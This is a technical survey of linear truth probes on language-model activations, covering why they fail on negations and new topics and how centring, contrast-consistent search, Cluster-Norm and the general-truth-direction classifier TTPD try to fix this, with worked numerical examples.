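# Removing topic- and dataset-specific variance to find general truth directions in language models

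## Truth probes and why they fail on new topics

A truth probe is a small classifier that sorts statements into true and false using the internal state of a large language model, a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The probe's only input is the numbers the model computes while processing each statement. Researchers hope that such probes can flag falsehoods even when the model's written output is fluent and confident. A probe often scores close to perfectly on the topic it was trained on, but its accuracy can drop to chance or below on a different topic, wording or kind of lie.

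Several methods try to make truth probes work on new topics by removing what is specific to a topic or dataset from the model's internal state, hoping that a general signal of truth remains. When a method raises scores on new topics, it may have found a representation of truth that the model uses across topics, or it may have combined unrelated cues into a better classifier. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect, with up to about 70 billion parameters. It is unclear how much of it applies to larger models.

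### Building a probe

Researchers train truth probes on statements whose truth or falsity is undisputed, roughly half of them false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used templates to produce sentences such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", along with number comparisons and Spanish–English translations.

The researcher feeds each statement to the model and records one activation, the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. The model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a running sum, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The activation is usually the value of that sum at the chosen layer. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the activation has 4,096 entries.

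Researchers choose which token and layer to use partly by experiment. Information in these models flows only forward, so only the last tokens of a statement can carry information about all of it. Marks and Tegmark checked this by patching. They took a prompt that ended with a false statement placing Chicago in Canada, and replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from a prompt that had Toronto in Chicago's place. Some of the replacements that pushed the model's output towards "TRUE" were at the end of the statement and its full stop. A common rule for choosing the layer is to take the one where true and false statements are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that this rule selects different layers for factual statements and arithmetic.

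Next comes the classifier. A linear probe scores an activation $a$ by its dot product with one learned vector $w$, plus a constant:

$$s(a) = w \cdot a + b$$

and calls the statement true if the score is above zero. If true and false statements separate along $w$, then $w$ is a truth direction. The simplest way to find one is the difference in means (also called mass-mean): average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract,

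$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}.$$

Logistic regression is the usual alternative. It converts the score into a probability and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the training labels as probable as possible.

Logistic regression and the difference in means can give different directions. If the truth direction is not at right angles to the direction of some unrelated feature, logistic regression tilts $w$ to cancel the interference, which helps on the training data but moves $w$ off the truth direction. The difference in means still follows the truth direction, provided the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark tested how each direction affects the model's output by adding it to the activations of false translation statements. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. With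 directions learned from city statements in LLaMA-2-13B, the difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two probes classified the translation statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the scores were nearly equal (0.58 and 0.55, respectively). At least in the smaller model, then, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much its direction influences the output.

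Papers on truth probes often report accuracy and AUROC. Accuracy is the share of statements that the probe labels correctly, and it depends on the constant $b$. AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks false statements above true ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing $b$ does not affect it.

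In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes could find a truth direction in any set of vectors. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. AUROC on unseen statements from the same dataset was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four probes with the real weights. This suggests that the probes detect something the model learned during training, which is not necessarily truth.

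### The negation failure

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, made one of the first serious attempts at a probe that works across topics. They compiled 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. Each topic is a domain, meaning a topic, dataset or type of truth or lie that researchers treat as one group in training or testing. Their probe was nonlinear, a small neural network with three hidden layers. They tested transfer by training it on five topics and measuring its accuracy on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% in OPT-6.7b and 83% in LLaMA-2-7b, where it ranged from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. OPT-6.7b was about 54% accurate when it was prompted with a few worked examples and asked whether a statement was true.

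Nearly all of these statements were affirmative. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) rebuilt the classifier on LLaMA 30b, a model with 33 billion parameters, and confirmed the good results on held-out topics. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the scientific facts and company statements ("The earth doesn't orbit the sun") and ran the test again. The table shows the percentage accuracy at three late layers.

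| Test statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 82.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Scientific facts, negated | 40.8 | 37.3 | 37.3 |
| Scientific facts, negated, with wider training | 52.6 | 56.8 | 60.1 |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| Companies, negated | 55.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Companies, negated, with wider training | 56.7 | 62.9 | 59.6 |

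Before the wider training, five of the six results on negated statements are worse than guessing. A badly placed threshold cannot explain this, because about half of the negated statements are true, so a probe that ranks them correctly but calls everything true still gets about 50%. To score clearly below that, a probe has to rank many false statements above true ones. For the "wider training" rows, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and the negated statements from the other topic to the training data, but the best result was still 63%. They concluded that the probes had probably found some other feature that correlates with truth in the training topics but stops doing so when the word "not" appears.

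In later work, the failure looks less universal. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to the weaker models, not to the probing technique. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, and they examined each model at only one layer. Poulis and colleagues tested each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a probe trained on affirmative city statements. It was nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 on, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on the negated versions was close to 0, meaning it ranked false statements above true ones. This reversal was gone by the middle layers. So some of the difference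 between models may reflect how far each had processed the statements by the layer studied. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace the reversal to a second direction whose sign depends on polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated).

### An additive model

It helps to have a formula in which to say what a probe has got hold of. Write the activation of a statement from domain $d$ as

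$$a = m_d + y\,(t + f_d) + e$$

where $y$ is $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false. The vector $m_d$ is the domain's mean activation (assuming equal numbers of true and false statements), $t$ is a truth vector shared by all domains, $f_d$ is a vector that goes along with truth in domain $d$ only, and $e$ is all other variation. This generalises a model that Bürger and colleagues fitted, in which the second truth-related term depended on polarity alone. It is a simplification: nothing guarantees that a real model adds these ingredients up so neatly.

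A probe that picks up $m_d$ responds to what a statement is about. If the training set has mostly true statements about cities and mostly false ones about animals, the difference in means partly points from animals to cities, so any new statement about a city gets a higher truth score. Even a direction without this bias can fail because of a dataset mean shift, the offset between two datasets' average activations, since a new domain's mean may push all of its statements over the threshold. Azaria and Mitchell reported a possible example when they applied their classifier to 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. It classified about 70% of them as true, when fewer than half were. At the last layer, accuracy was 62%, though AUROC was 0.76, and choosing a new threshold on 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. Their explanation was that the truth of free-form sentences is less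 clear-cut, but a mean shift would produce the same pattern.

With $f_d$ the problem is harder to spot, because a probe that relies on it does well in its own domain and fails only where the cue is missing or reversed. One such cue is text probability. Marks and Tegmark found that the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a city statement correlates with its truth at 0.85. For negated city statements the correlation is −0.63, since the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France. When they trained probes to tell likely from unlikely nonfactual text, the probes did worse than chance on some of the datasets where probability and truth diverge. Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that would pass unnoticed in the original training topics: being true and free of negation, being true and easy to verify online, and being commonly believed. Bürger and colleagues found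 direct signs of topic-specific vectors. After they removed their two truth-related directions from the activations, true and false city statements still separated, but along a direction that was useless for other topics.

A probe that picks up $e$ has fitted a chance correlation in its training sample. Marks and Tegmark found that LLaMA-2-7B's representations of number comparisons cluster by surface features, such as whether the token "eighty" is present. If comparisons containing "eighty" happened to be true more often than the rest, the difference in means would tilt towards "eighty". More data from the same template shrinks this error but does not reduce $f_d$.

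The formula also gives the conditions for transfer. Within one domain, if $e$ averages out, the difference in means is

$$\mu^{+} - \mu^{-} = 2\,(t + f_d),$$

so a probe from a single domain always contains that domain's private cue along with whatever is shared. Apply it to another domain $d'$ and, apart from a constant offset and some noise, the score of a statement is proportional to

$$y\,(t + f_d)\cdot(t + f_{d'}).$$

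The probe transfers if the dot product is large and positive, performs at chance if it is near zero, and scores truths below falsehoods if it is negative. Poulis and colleagues saw this last pattern in the early layers. Marks and Tegmark observed a similar shift with model size. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separate in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B, but in a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter model.

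### Two explanations of an improved probe

Suppose a method removes topic-specific variance and the resulting probe does better across domains. Under the shared-feature explanation, $t$ is real, and the probe improved because the method removed the vectors $m_d$ and $f_d$, which had obscured $t$.

There is some reason to expect that $t$ exists. Azaria and Mitchell argued that a model which has just processed "The sun orbits the Earth" will predict the next words better if it represents the statement as false, because a correction is likely to follow. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, built a one-layer toy model in which this happens. In its data, true statements appear alongside other true ones and false alongside false, and the network first memorises individual facts and later separates true from false linearly. This shows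 one way $t$ could arise, but not that it arises this way in large models. Marks and Tegmark provide more direct evidence. Their probes trained on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of translation statements correctly in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, and the two datasets share no obvious surface cue.

On the better-fitting explanation, $t$ is zero. Each domain has only its own $f_d$, and the method has found a vector that combines them. This is easier than it sounds, because activations have thousands of dimensions and there is plenty of room for domain-specific vectors at right angles to one another. (Marks and Tegmark did find nearly perpendicular directions for some datasets and their negations.) Take $w$ to be the sum of the $f_d$ over all training domains. If these are perpendicular, then

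$$w \cdot y f_d = y\,\lVert f_d \rVert^2$$

in every one of them, and so, once the offsets are dealt with, a single linear probe separates true from false in all the domains without any common feature behind it. Success after joint training is therefore weak evidence for $t$. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on all domains together perform well even where transfer between pairs of domains is poor, and takes this as confirmation that domain-general directions exist. Taken alone, the result is also what one would expect with $t$ at zero. A domain that played no part in the training is more informative, since a sum of unrelated cues should be at chance there. Even that test can mislead if the new domain's cue happens to resemble one of the old ones.

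Even if $t$ is real, it might not represent truth, because it is defined as whatever the domains share. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot use their simple, uncontroversial statements to distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

With finitely many domains, the data do not determine the split between the shared truth vector $t$ and the domain-specific vectors $f_d$. Any estimate of $t$ therefore requires an added assumption about the $f_d$, for instance that they average to zero over the domains the researcher collected. If they do not, their average is wrongly included in the estimate of $t$.

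## Subtracting each dataset's mean activation

The domain mean $m_d$ is the easiest term of the additive model to remove, because estimating it takes no truth labels. The researcher averages the activations of all the statements in a dataset and subtracts that average, $\bar a_d$, from each of them:

$$\tilde a = a - \bar a_d$$

Subtracting each dataset's mean activation is called centring. If half of the statements in a dataset are true, the mean is close to $m_d$, and the centred activation is roughly $y\,(t + f_d) + e$. Centring removes the dataset mean shift but leaves the domain-specific cue $f_d$ at full strength, so even a large gain from centring would not show that a shared truth vector $t$ exists.

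### A worked example

Suppose datasets A and B are the same size and activations have only two entries. A has the offset (10, 0), B has the offset (0, 0), and both have the truth vector (0, 1). The activations contain no noise or domain-specific cues, so the first entry depends only on the topic and the second only on truth. In A, 90% of the statements are true, compared with 10% in B.

| Dataset | True | False | True, centred | False, centred |
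|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (90% true) | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | (0, 0.2) | (0, −1.8) |
| B (10% true) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1.8) | (0, −0.2) |

If the two datasets are pooled without centring, the true statements average (9, 1), because nine tenths of them come from A, and the false statements average (1, −1). The difference in means is (8, 2), which is mostly a difference in topic. A probe with this direction and a threshold halfway between the two averages classifies everything in A as true and everything in B as false, which makes it 90% accurate on the training data. On a balanced dataset with the same offset as A, it would classify every statement as true and score 50%.

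We now subtract each dataset's mean before comparing true and false statements. The mean of A is (10, 0.8) and the mean of B is (0, −0.8). After subtraction, the true statements average (0, 0.36) and the false ones (0, −0.36), so the difference in means is (0, 0.72). This difference lies entirely along the truth axis, but it is shorter than the (0, 2) that two balanced datasets would give, because each dataset's mean contained some of the truth signal and centring removed it. If a share $p$ of A and $1-p$ of B is true, the length is $8p(1-p)$. It falls to zero when A is all true and B all false, because nothing in the data then distinguishes truth from topic.

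With truth labels, computing the difference in means within each dataset and averaging the results also removes the topic, and gives (0, 2) here. Centring is more useful when there are no labels.

### What centring cannot change

Take a fixed direction $w$ and centre the data it scores:

$$w \cdot (a - \bar a_d) = w \cdot a - w \cdot \bar a_d$$

The last term is the same for every statement in the dataset, so it shifts all the scores by the same amount. Their order doesn't change, and neither does the AUROC within that dataset. Centring the test data therefore cannot correct a probe that ranks false statements above true ones, such as the early-layer probes that Poulis and colleagues tested on negations. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports another example from Llama-3.3-70B, where a probe trained on a dataset of "expectation inverted" lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on other types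 of truth, which centring would not change.

Centring the training data can change AUROC only by changing the direction learned from that data. It often leaves the difference-in-means direction unchanged. If every dataset has the same share of true statements, such as one half, each dataset makes up the same fraction of the pooled true statements as of the pooled false ones. Subtracting the dataset means then shifts both pooled averages equally, so the difference between them stays the same. Researchers usually build truth datasets to be roughly balanced, so centring is unlikely to improve a difference-in-means probe much.

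Centring does make a difference when the data is unbalanced. If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both entries in the example, the AUROC within each dataset is about 0.63 for the uncentred direction (8, 2) and 0.92 for the centred direction.

Even with balanced data, centring can help a fit that uses the pooled covariance. For example, linear discriminant analysis multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which reduces the weight on directions where the activations vary a lot for reasons other than truth. Without centring, the gap between datasets is part of that variation. Suppose the two offsets and the noise stay the same, but both datasets are half true and the truth vector is (1, 1), so that the first entry also carries some truth. The uncentred fit gives the first entry almost no weight because topic dominates it, and reaches an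 AUROC of about 0.93 within each dataset. After centring, the fit weights both entries equally and reaches 0.98. Logistic regression can similarly lose part of the truth signal.

Principal component analysis benefits most from centring because it looks for the directions of greatest variance without using labels. In the balanced version of the original example, topic contributes a variance of 25 and truth a variance of 1, so the first component captures topic until centring removes it. Bürger and colleagues found that two truth-related components accounted for about 10% of the variance in raw activations, but over 60% after they centred by topic and averaged within each class, though the averaging also removed much unrelated variance.

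Finally, centring removes the mean shifts that misplace a threshold. Accuracy can then rise a lot while AUROC within each dataset stays the same. If a paper reports only accuracy, readers can't tell whether centring produced a better truth direction or a better-placed threshold.

### The cost at test time

To centre a new dataset, a researcher needs a collection of unlabelled statements from it to compute the mean activation. A single statement is not enough, because its activation equals the mean, and subtracting the mean leaves zero.

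The share of true statements in a batch also matters. In a batch of only true statements, the mean is $m_d + t + f_d$, and subtracting it removes the whole truth signal. Only noise remains, so a probe with its threshold at zero labels about half of the statements false. The same happens in a batch of only false statements. Accuracy also falls in less extreme batches. Suppose 90% of a batch is true, the truth vector is (0, 1) and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. After subtraction, the true statements average 0.2 and the false ones −1.8, so the probe mislabels 42% of the true statements. Its overall accuracy is about 62%, compared with 84% with the right offset. This is a problem for lie detection because a model that is usually honest will produce batches of mostly true statements.

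A researcher who only wants to rank the statements within one dataset can avoid the problem by centring the training data but not the test data. Classifying each statement as true or false still requires a threshold. Methods that project out a fixed set of directions need no dataset label or mean at test time.

### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an early method that depends on centring. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used it to look for a truth direction without truth labels. They wrote out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and called the two texts a contrast pair. They then recorded the model's activation at the last token of each text.

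The two activations differ because the last word differs and because one answer is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the word, Burns and colleagues centred the "Yes" completions and the "No" completions separately, as if they were two datasets. (They also rescaled the activations, but found this less essential.) They then trained a linear probe, which converts its score into a probability $p$, to minimise the following loss, averaged over all questions:

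$$\left[p(x^{+}) - (1 - p(x^{-}))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^{+}),\, p(x^{-})\}^2$$

Here $x^{+}$ is the text that ends in "Yes" and $x^{-}$ the one that ends in "No". The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is zero when one of them is zero, so it penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Without centring, a probe could bring the loss close to zero by calling every "Yes" true and every "No" false. Centring removes that solution, provided that the right answers are balanced between "Yes" and "No", as Burns and colleagues made sure they were. If nearly every right answer had been "Yes", subtracting the "Yes" mean would have removed most of the truth signal.

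Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. Averaged over five of the models (the sixth had already been trained on most of the datasets), CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up half the time, were 67.2% accurate, and logistic regression with truth labels reached 83.7%. They also tried a much simpler method, in which they subtracted the two centred activations in each pair, took the first principal component of the differences and split the questions at zero. This was 70.1% accurate, almost as good as CCS, which suggests that CCS's accuracy comes mostly from the pairs and the centring, and very little from the consistency loss.

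CCS also seemed to transfer. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly above the 71.2% for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. Burns and colleagues took this as a sign that models may represent truth independently of the task. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because they normalised each dataset separately in the transfer tests, so the probe benefited from each new dataset's own means. The loss also does not determine which side of the probe is "true". In their evaluations they tried both labellings on a test set and kept the more accurate one, which would hide a direction that ranks false answers above true ones on a new dataset.

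They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a series of absurdly wrong answers. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, this lowered the accuracy of the adjusted answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correct answers had much the same effect on the model, so the drop may have come from the odd format of the prompt rather than from the model imitating false answers. The result therefore does not establish that CCS found correct answers that the model represented internally but did not output.

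### Distractor words

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss cannot single out truth. Let $h$ be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, with $h = 1$ if it does and 0 if not. A probe that outputs $h$ for the "Yes" text and $1 - h$ for the "No" text has zero loss, because the outputs add up to one and one of them is zero. The probe's answer to the question is then $h$. The proof does not show that a linear probe could compute every such property, or that training would find it, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what the method finds in practice.

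The experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Each prompt contained a review and ended by calling it "positive" or "negative". The word "Banana" was added to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, with both prompts in a contrast pair getting the same word. Without the extra words, CCS and two other unsupervised methods (the first principal component and a clustering algorithm, k-means) classified the reviews well. With the extra words, the accuracy of all three fell to 50%. The principal component and k-means sorted the prompts by the extra word instead. CCS gave different results depending on its random starting point, and in a substantial number of the 50 runs it told "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

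At first sight, this should not happen. Both texts in a pair contain the same extra word, so its effect ought to cancel when the probe compares them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, suggest that the model also represents the combination of the extra word and the answer. In the notation of the additive model, let $s$ be $+1$ if the text ends in "positive" and $-1$ if it ends in "negative", $\ell$ be $+1$ for a favourable review and $-1$ for an unfavourable one, and $z$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed". The text is true when $s$ and $\ell$ match, so $y = s\ell$, and

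$$a = m_s + s\ell\, t + z\,k + s z\, g + e$$

where $k$ is the direction of the extra word and $g$ the direction of its combination with the answer. Centring the "positive" and "negative" texts separately removes $m_s$. It does not touch $g$, because each group contains both extra words equally often and the $g$ term averages to zero. Subtracting one text of a pair from the other cancels $k$ and leaves, apart from noise,

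$$2\,(\ell\, t + z\, g)$$

Both directions now satisfy the consistency loss, and Laurito and colleagues show that the loss favours the one with greater variance. Their explanation depends on the model having a direction like $g$, and they cite an earlier finding that models represent such combinations of features.

Random words at the end of a review are artificial, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a stated opinion. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews with whom everyone agrees, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative. Her opinion was chosen at random, but the unsupervised probes predicted it instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have been tracking Alice's belief, however. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe that checks whether the two sentiment words in the prompt match would give the same results, and $g$ stands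 for this kind of combination.

In a subtler version, the prompt's worked examples showed that Alice always answers wrongly when the topic is a company, but the prompt didn't give her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on companies but stayed accurate on other topics. The other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the right answer.

CCS has also done poorly as a baseline. When Bürger and colleagues trained it on pairs of affirmative and negated statements and tested it on a topic left out of training, it averaged 84.8% accuracy, while logistic regression averaged 94.6%. CCS's accuracy also varied far more across training samples, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points compared with 0.7 for logistic regression.

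### Cluster-Norm

If a whole-dataset mean misses the distractor because "Banana" and "Shed" prompts balance out, the obvious remedy is to centre the two kinds of prompt separately. This requires knowing which prompts belong together, and in a real dataset nobody may know what the distractor is. Cluster-Norm, the method of Laurito and colleagues, uses clustering to find the groups:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair. In the formula above, the terms in $t$ and $g$ cancel, because $s$ has opposite signs in the two texts, but the word direction $k$ remains.
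2. Cluster these averages. Laurito and colleagues used HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "positive" texts and, separately, the "negative" ones. If a cluster contains only "Banana" prompts, $g$ has the same sign in all of its "positive" texts, so it is part of their mean and disappears.
4. Train CCS, or take the first principal component of the differences, as before.

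The table gives the accuracy on film reviews with Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. "Standard" means centring over the whole dataset.

| Distractor | Method | Standard | Cluster-Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Random words | First principal component | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Alice's stated opinion | First principal component | 0.68 | 0.69 |

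All four results improve, though the last by only 0.01, and none matches logistic regression trained with labels (0.94 with random words, 0.85 with the opinion). Laurito and colleagues repeated the tests on five other models of similar or smaller size. Cluster-Norm usually helped these models too, but less with the opinion than with the random words, and it made Phi-2's opinion results worse. They could not reproduce the subtler experiment with Alice and the companies, because none of their CCS probes followed Alice's wrong answers, even with standard centring. They attributed this to Mistral-7B being much smaller than Chinchilla.

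They clustered only the training data. At test time they centred the whole test set in the standard way, reasoning that a pair from a new dataset might not fit any of the training clusters. So the improvement comes from a better direction, not from clustering the test data. But the training and test prompts came from the same dataset and had the same kind of distractor, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer between topics.

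Cluster-Norm can have a problem similar to that of the all-true batch, because it works only if the average of a contrast pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues say that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study. It may not hold for film reviews, because both texts in a pair contain the review, so their average could carry information about whether the review is favourable. If the clustering put favourable reviews together, $\ell$ would be constant within the cluster, and centring would remove $t$ along with the distractor.

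The method also doesn't help when the wording of the prompt changes the truth signal itself. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS did better on a set of trick questions when the prompt told the model to take each one literally and avoid common myths. Laurito and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a different dataset, where CCS accuracy was 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 when the instructions were addressed to a "Professor Smith". Accuracy was nearly the same with Cluster-Norm, at 0.65 and 0.76.

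## Separating a general truth direction from the effect of negation

Centring leaves the domain-specific cue $f_d$ unchanged. To remove part of it, a researcher has to know something about how it varies between datasets. Negation is a convenient case because a cue that correlates with truth in affirmative statements, such as a familiar pairing of city and country, correlates with falsehood in their negations. Bürger and colleagues used this reversal to split the truth signal into a part that stays the same under negation and a part that changes sign.

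### Fitting the two directions

They used six topics: city locations, Spanish translations, chemical symbols, animal classes, inventors' home countries and assorted scientific facts. Each topic has one dataset of affirmative statements and one of the same statements with "not" inserted, which makes twelve datasets. They recorded the activation at each statement's last token in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and approximated it as

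$$a \approx m_d + y\,t_G + y\,p_d\,t_P$$

Here $m_d$ and $y$ are the dataset mean and the truth label, as before, and the polarity $p_d$ is $+1$ for an affirmative dataset and $-1$ for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of dataset. The polarity-sensitive truth direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. The direction $t_G$ corresponds to $t$ in the additive model, and $p_d\,t_P$ replaces $f_d$.

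The fit uses least squares: it takes each dataset's average activation as $m_d$ and finds the $t_G$ and $t_P$ that minimise the summed squared distance between the real activations and their approximations. When the training data are balanced for truth and polarity, the solution is simple. Let $t_A$ be half the difference in means for affirmative statements, and $t_N$ the same for negated ones. Then

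$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A + t_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_A - t_N).$$

The direction $t_P$ tracks whether a statement would be true without the "not", rather than its polarity. The product $y\,p_d$ is $+1$ for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and also for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated.

### Why affirmative probes fail on negations

Adding and subtracting the two directions gives $t_A = t_G + t_P$ and $t_N = t_G - t_P$. A difference-in-means probe trained only on affirmative statements therefore learns $t_G + t_P$, while the truth signal in a negated statement is $y\,(t_G - t_P)$. Apart from an offset and noise, the probe's score for a negated statement is

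$$y\,(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = y\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right).$$

The outcome depends on which of the two vectors is longer. The table shows the scores for $t_G = (1, 0)$ and three versions of $t_P$.

| $t_P$ | Affirmative, true | Affirmative, false | Negated, true | Negated, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.5) | 1.25 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
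| (0, 2) | 5 | −5 | −3 | 3 |

The probe separates true from false affirmative statements in every row. The gap is widest in the last row, where the probe ranks negated false statements above negated true ones. A probe that uses only $t_G$ would score every true statement at 1 and every false one at −1.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports an example of the last row in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative facts left out of the fit but 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated facts. The cosine similarity between $t_A$ and $t_N$, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.415. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ are equally long, $t_P$ is about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$ in this model.

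### Evidence for the two directions

Bürger and colleagues tested transfer by fitting both directions on five topics and measuring AUROC on the sixth. AUROC along $t_G$ was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. AUROC along $t_P$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones. So $t_P$ transfers to new topics as reliably as $t_G$, although it does not track truth. Testing on a held-out topic cannot distinguish the two directions if all the statements are affirmative, as nearly all of Azaria and Mitchell's were.

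Principal component analysis gave nearly the same two directions. The two components that explained over 60% of the variance after centring and averaging had cosine similarities of 0.98 with $t_G$ and 0.97 with $t_P$. If the twelve datasets had orthogonal truth vectors of equal length, any two components would explain only a sixth of the variance. The datasets clearly share a lot, but up to 40% of the variance between the averages lies outside the two components. Bürger and colleagues found no third large component when they added German translations and compound statements joined by "and" or "or".

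City statements also have a topic-specific cue, which remained after Bürger and colleagues projected out $t_G$ and $t_P$ and did not transfer to other topics. For this reason, the fit should include the same number of statements from each topic. The city dataset contains 1,496 of the 3,167 affirmative statements, so without balancing, its cue would receive nearly half of the total weight. Even with balanced topics, the estimate of $t_G$ includes a sixth of each topic's cue.

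The projection test does not by itself support the shared-feature explanation, because it would give the same result if there were no shared vector and $t_G$ were only the average of six unrelated cues. Projecting out that average would leave most of the city cue in place, and the remainder would still fail on other topics. The AUROC close to 1 on held-out topics is stronger evidence for a shared feature.

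However, when the training data included conjunctions as well as city statements, a direction learned after the projection did transfer to compound statements on other topics. The datasets therefore share some structure that the two directions do not capture. Bürger and colleagues consider this extra structure minor, since a direction trained on simple affirmative and negated statements already separates true compound statements from false ones well.

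True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separated along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues infer that the model does not represent every statement as either affirmative or negated. There may be another reason. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent a feature like "close association", which links Beijing with China. Such a feature would behave like $t_P$ on city statements and their negations, but it would not separate true comparisons from false ones, because fifty-one is no more closely associated with a smaller number than with a larger one.

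### The TTPD classifier

Bürger and colleagues turned $t_G$ into a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Training has four steps:

1. Fit $t_G$ by least squares on balanced affirmative and negated statements, as above.
2. Train a logistic regression to tell affirmative from negated statements. Its direction, $v$, represents polarity itself, unlike $t_P$.
3. Project each training activation onto $t_G$ and $v$, which leaves two numbers per statement.
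4. Train a second logistic regression to predict truth from these two numbers.

Step 2 is there because affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along $t_G$. A new statement needs no polarity label and no dataset mean. TTPD computes its two projections and scores it as

$$\alpha\,(t_G\cdot a) + \beta\,(v\cdot a) + c = (\alpha\,t_G + \beta\,v)\cdot a + c,$$

which makes TTPD an ordinary linear probe whose direction comes from an unusual fitting procedure. It does not use $t_P$ to classify anything.

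All the probes had the same balanced training data, so the comparison was fair in that respect. Bürger and colleagues also gave the difference in means a learned threshold. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over training samples.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.2 | 94.6 ± 0.7 | 92.2 ± 0.4 |
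| Role-played lies | 93.8 ± 1.5 | 79 ± 8 | 90.5 ± 1.5 |

Logistic regression is slightly ahead on unseen topics, where the three methods are within 2.4 points of one another. Some of TTPD's remaining errors come from a misplaced threshold. When the city statements were held out, TTPD misclassified about 200 false statements and no true ones, even though the two groups separated perfectly along $t_G$. A shift in the dataset mean produces this pattern.

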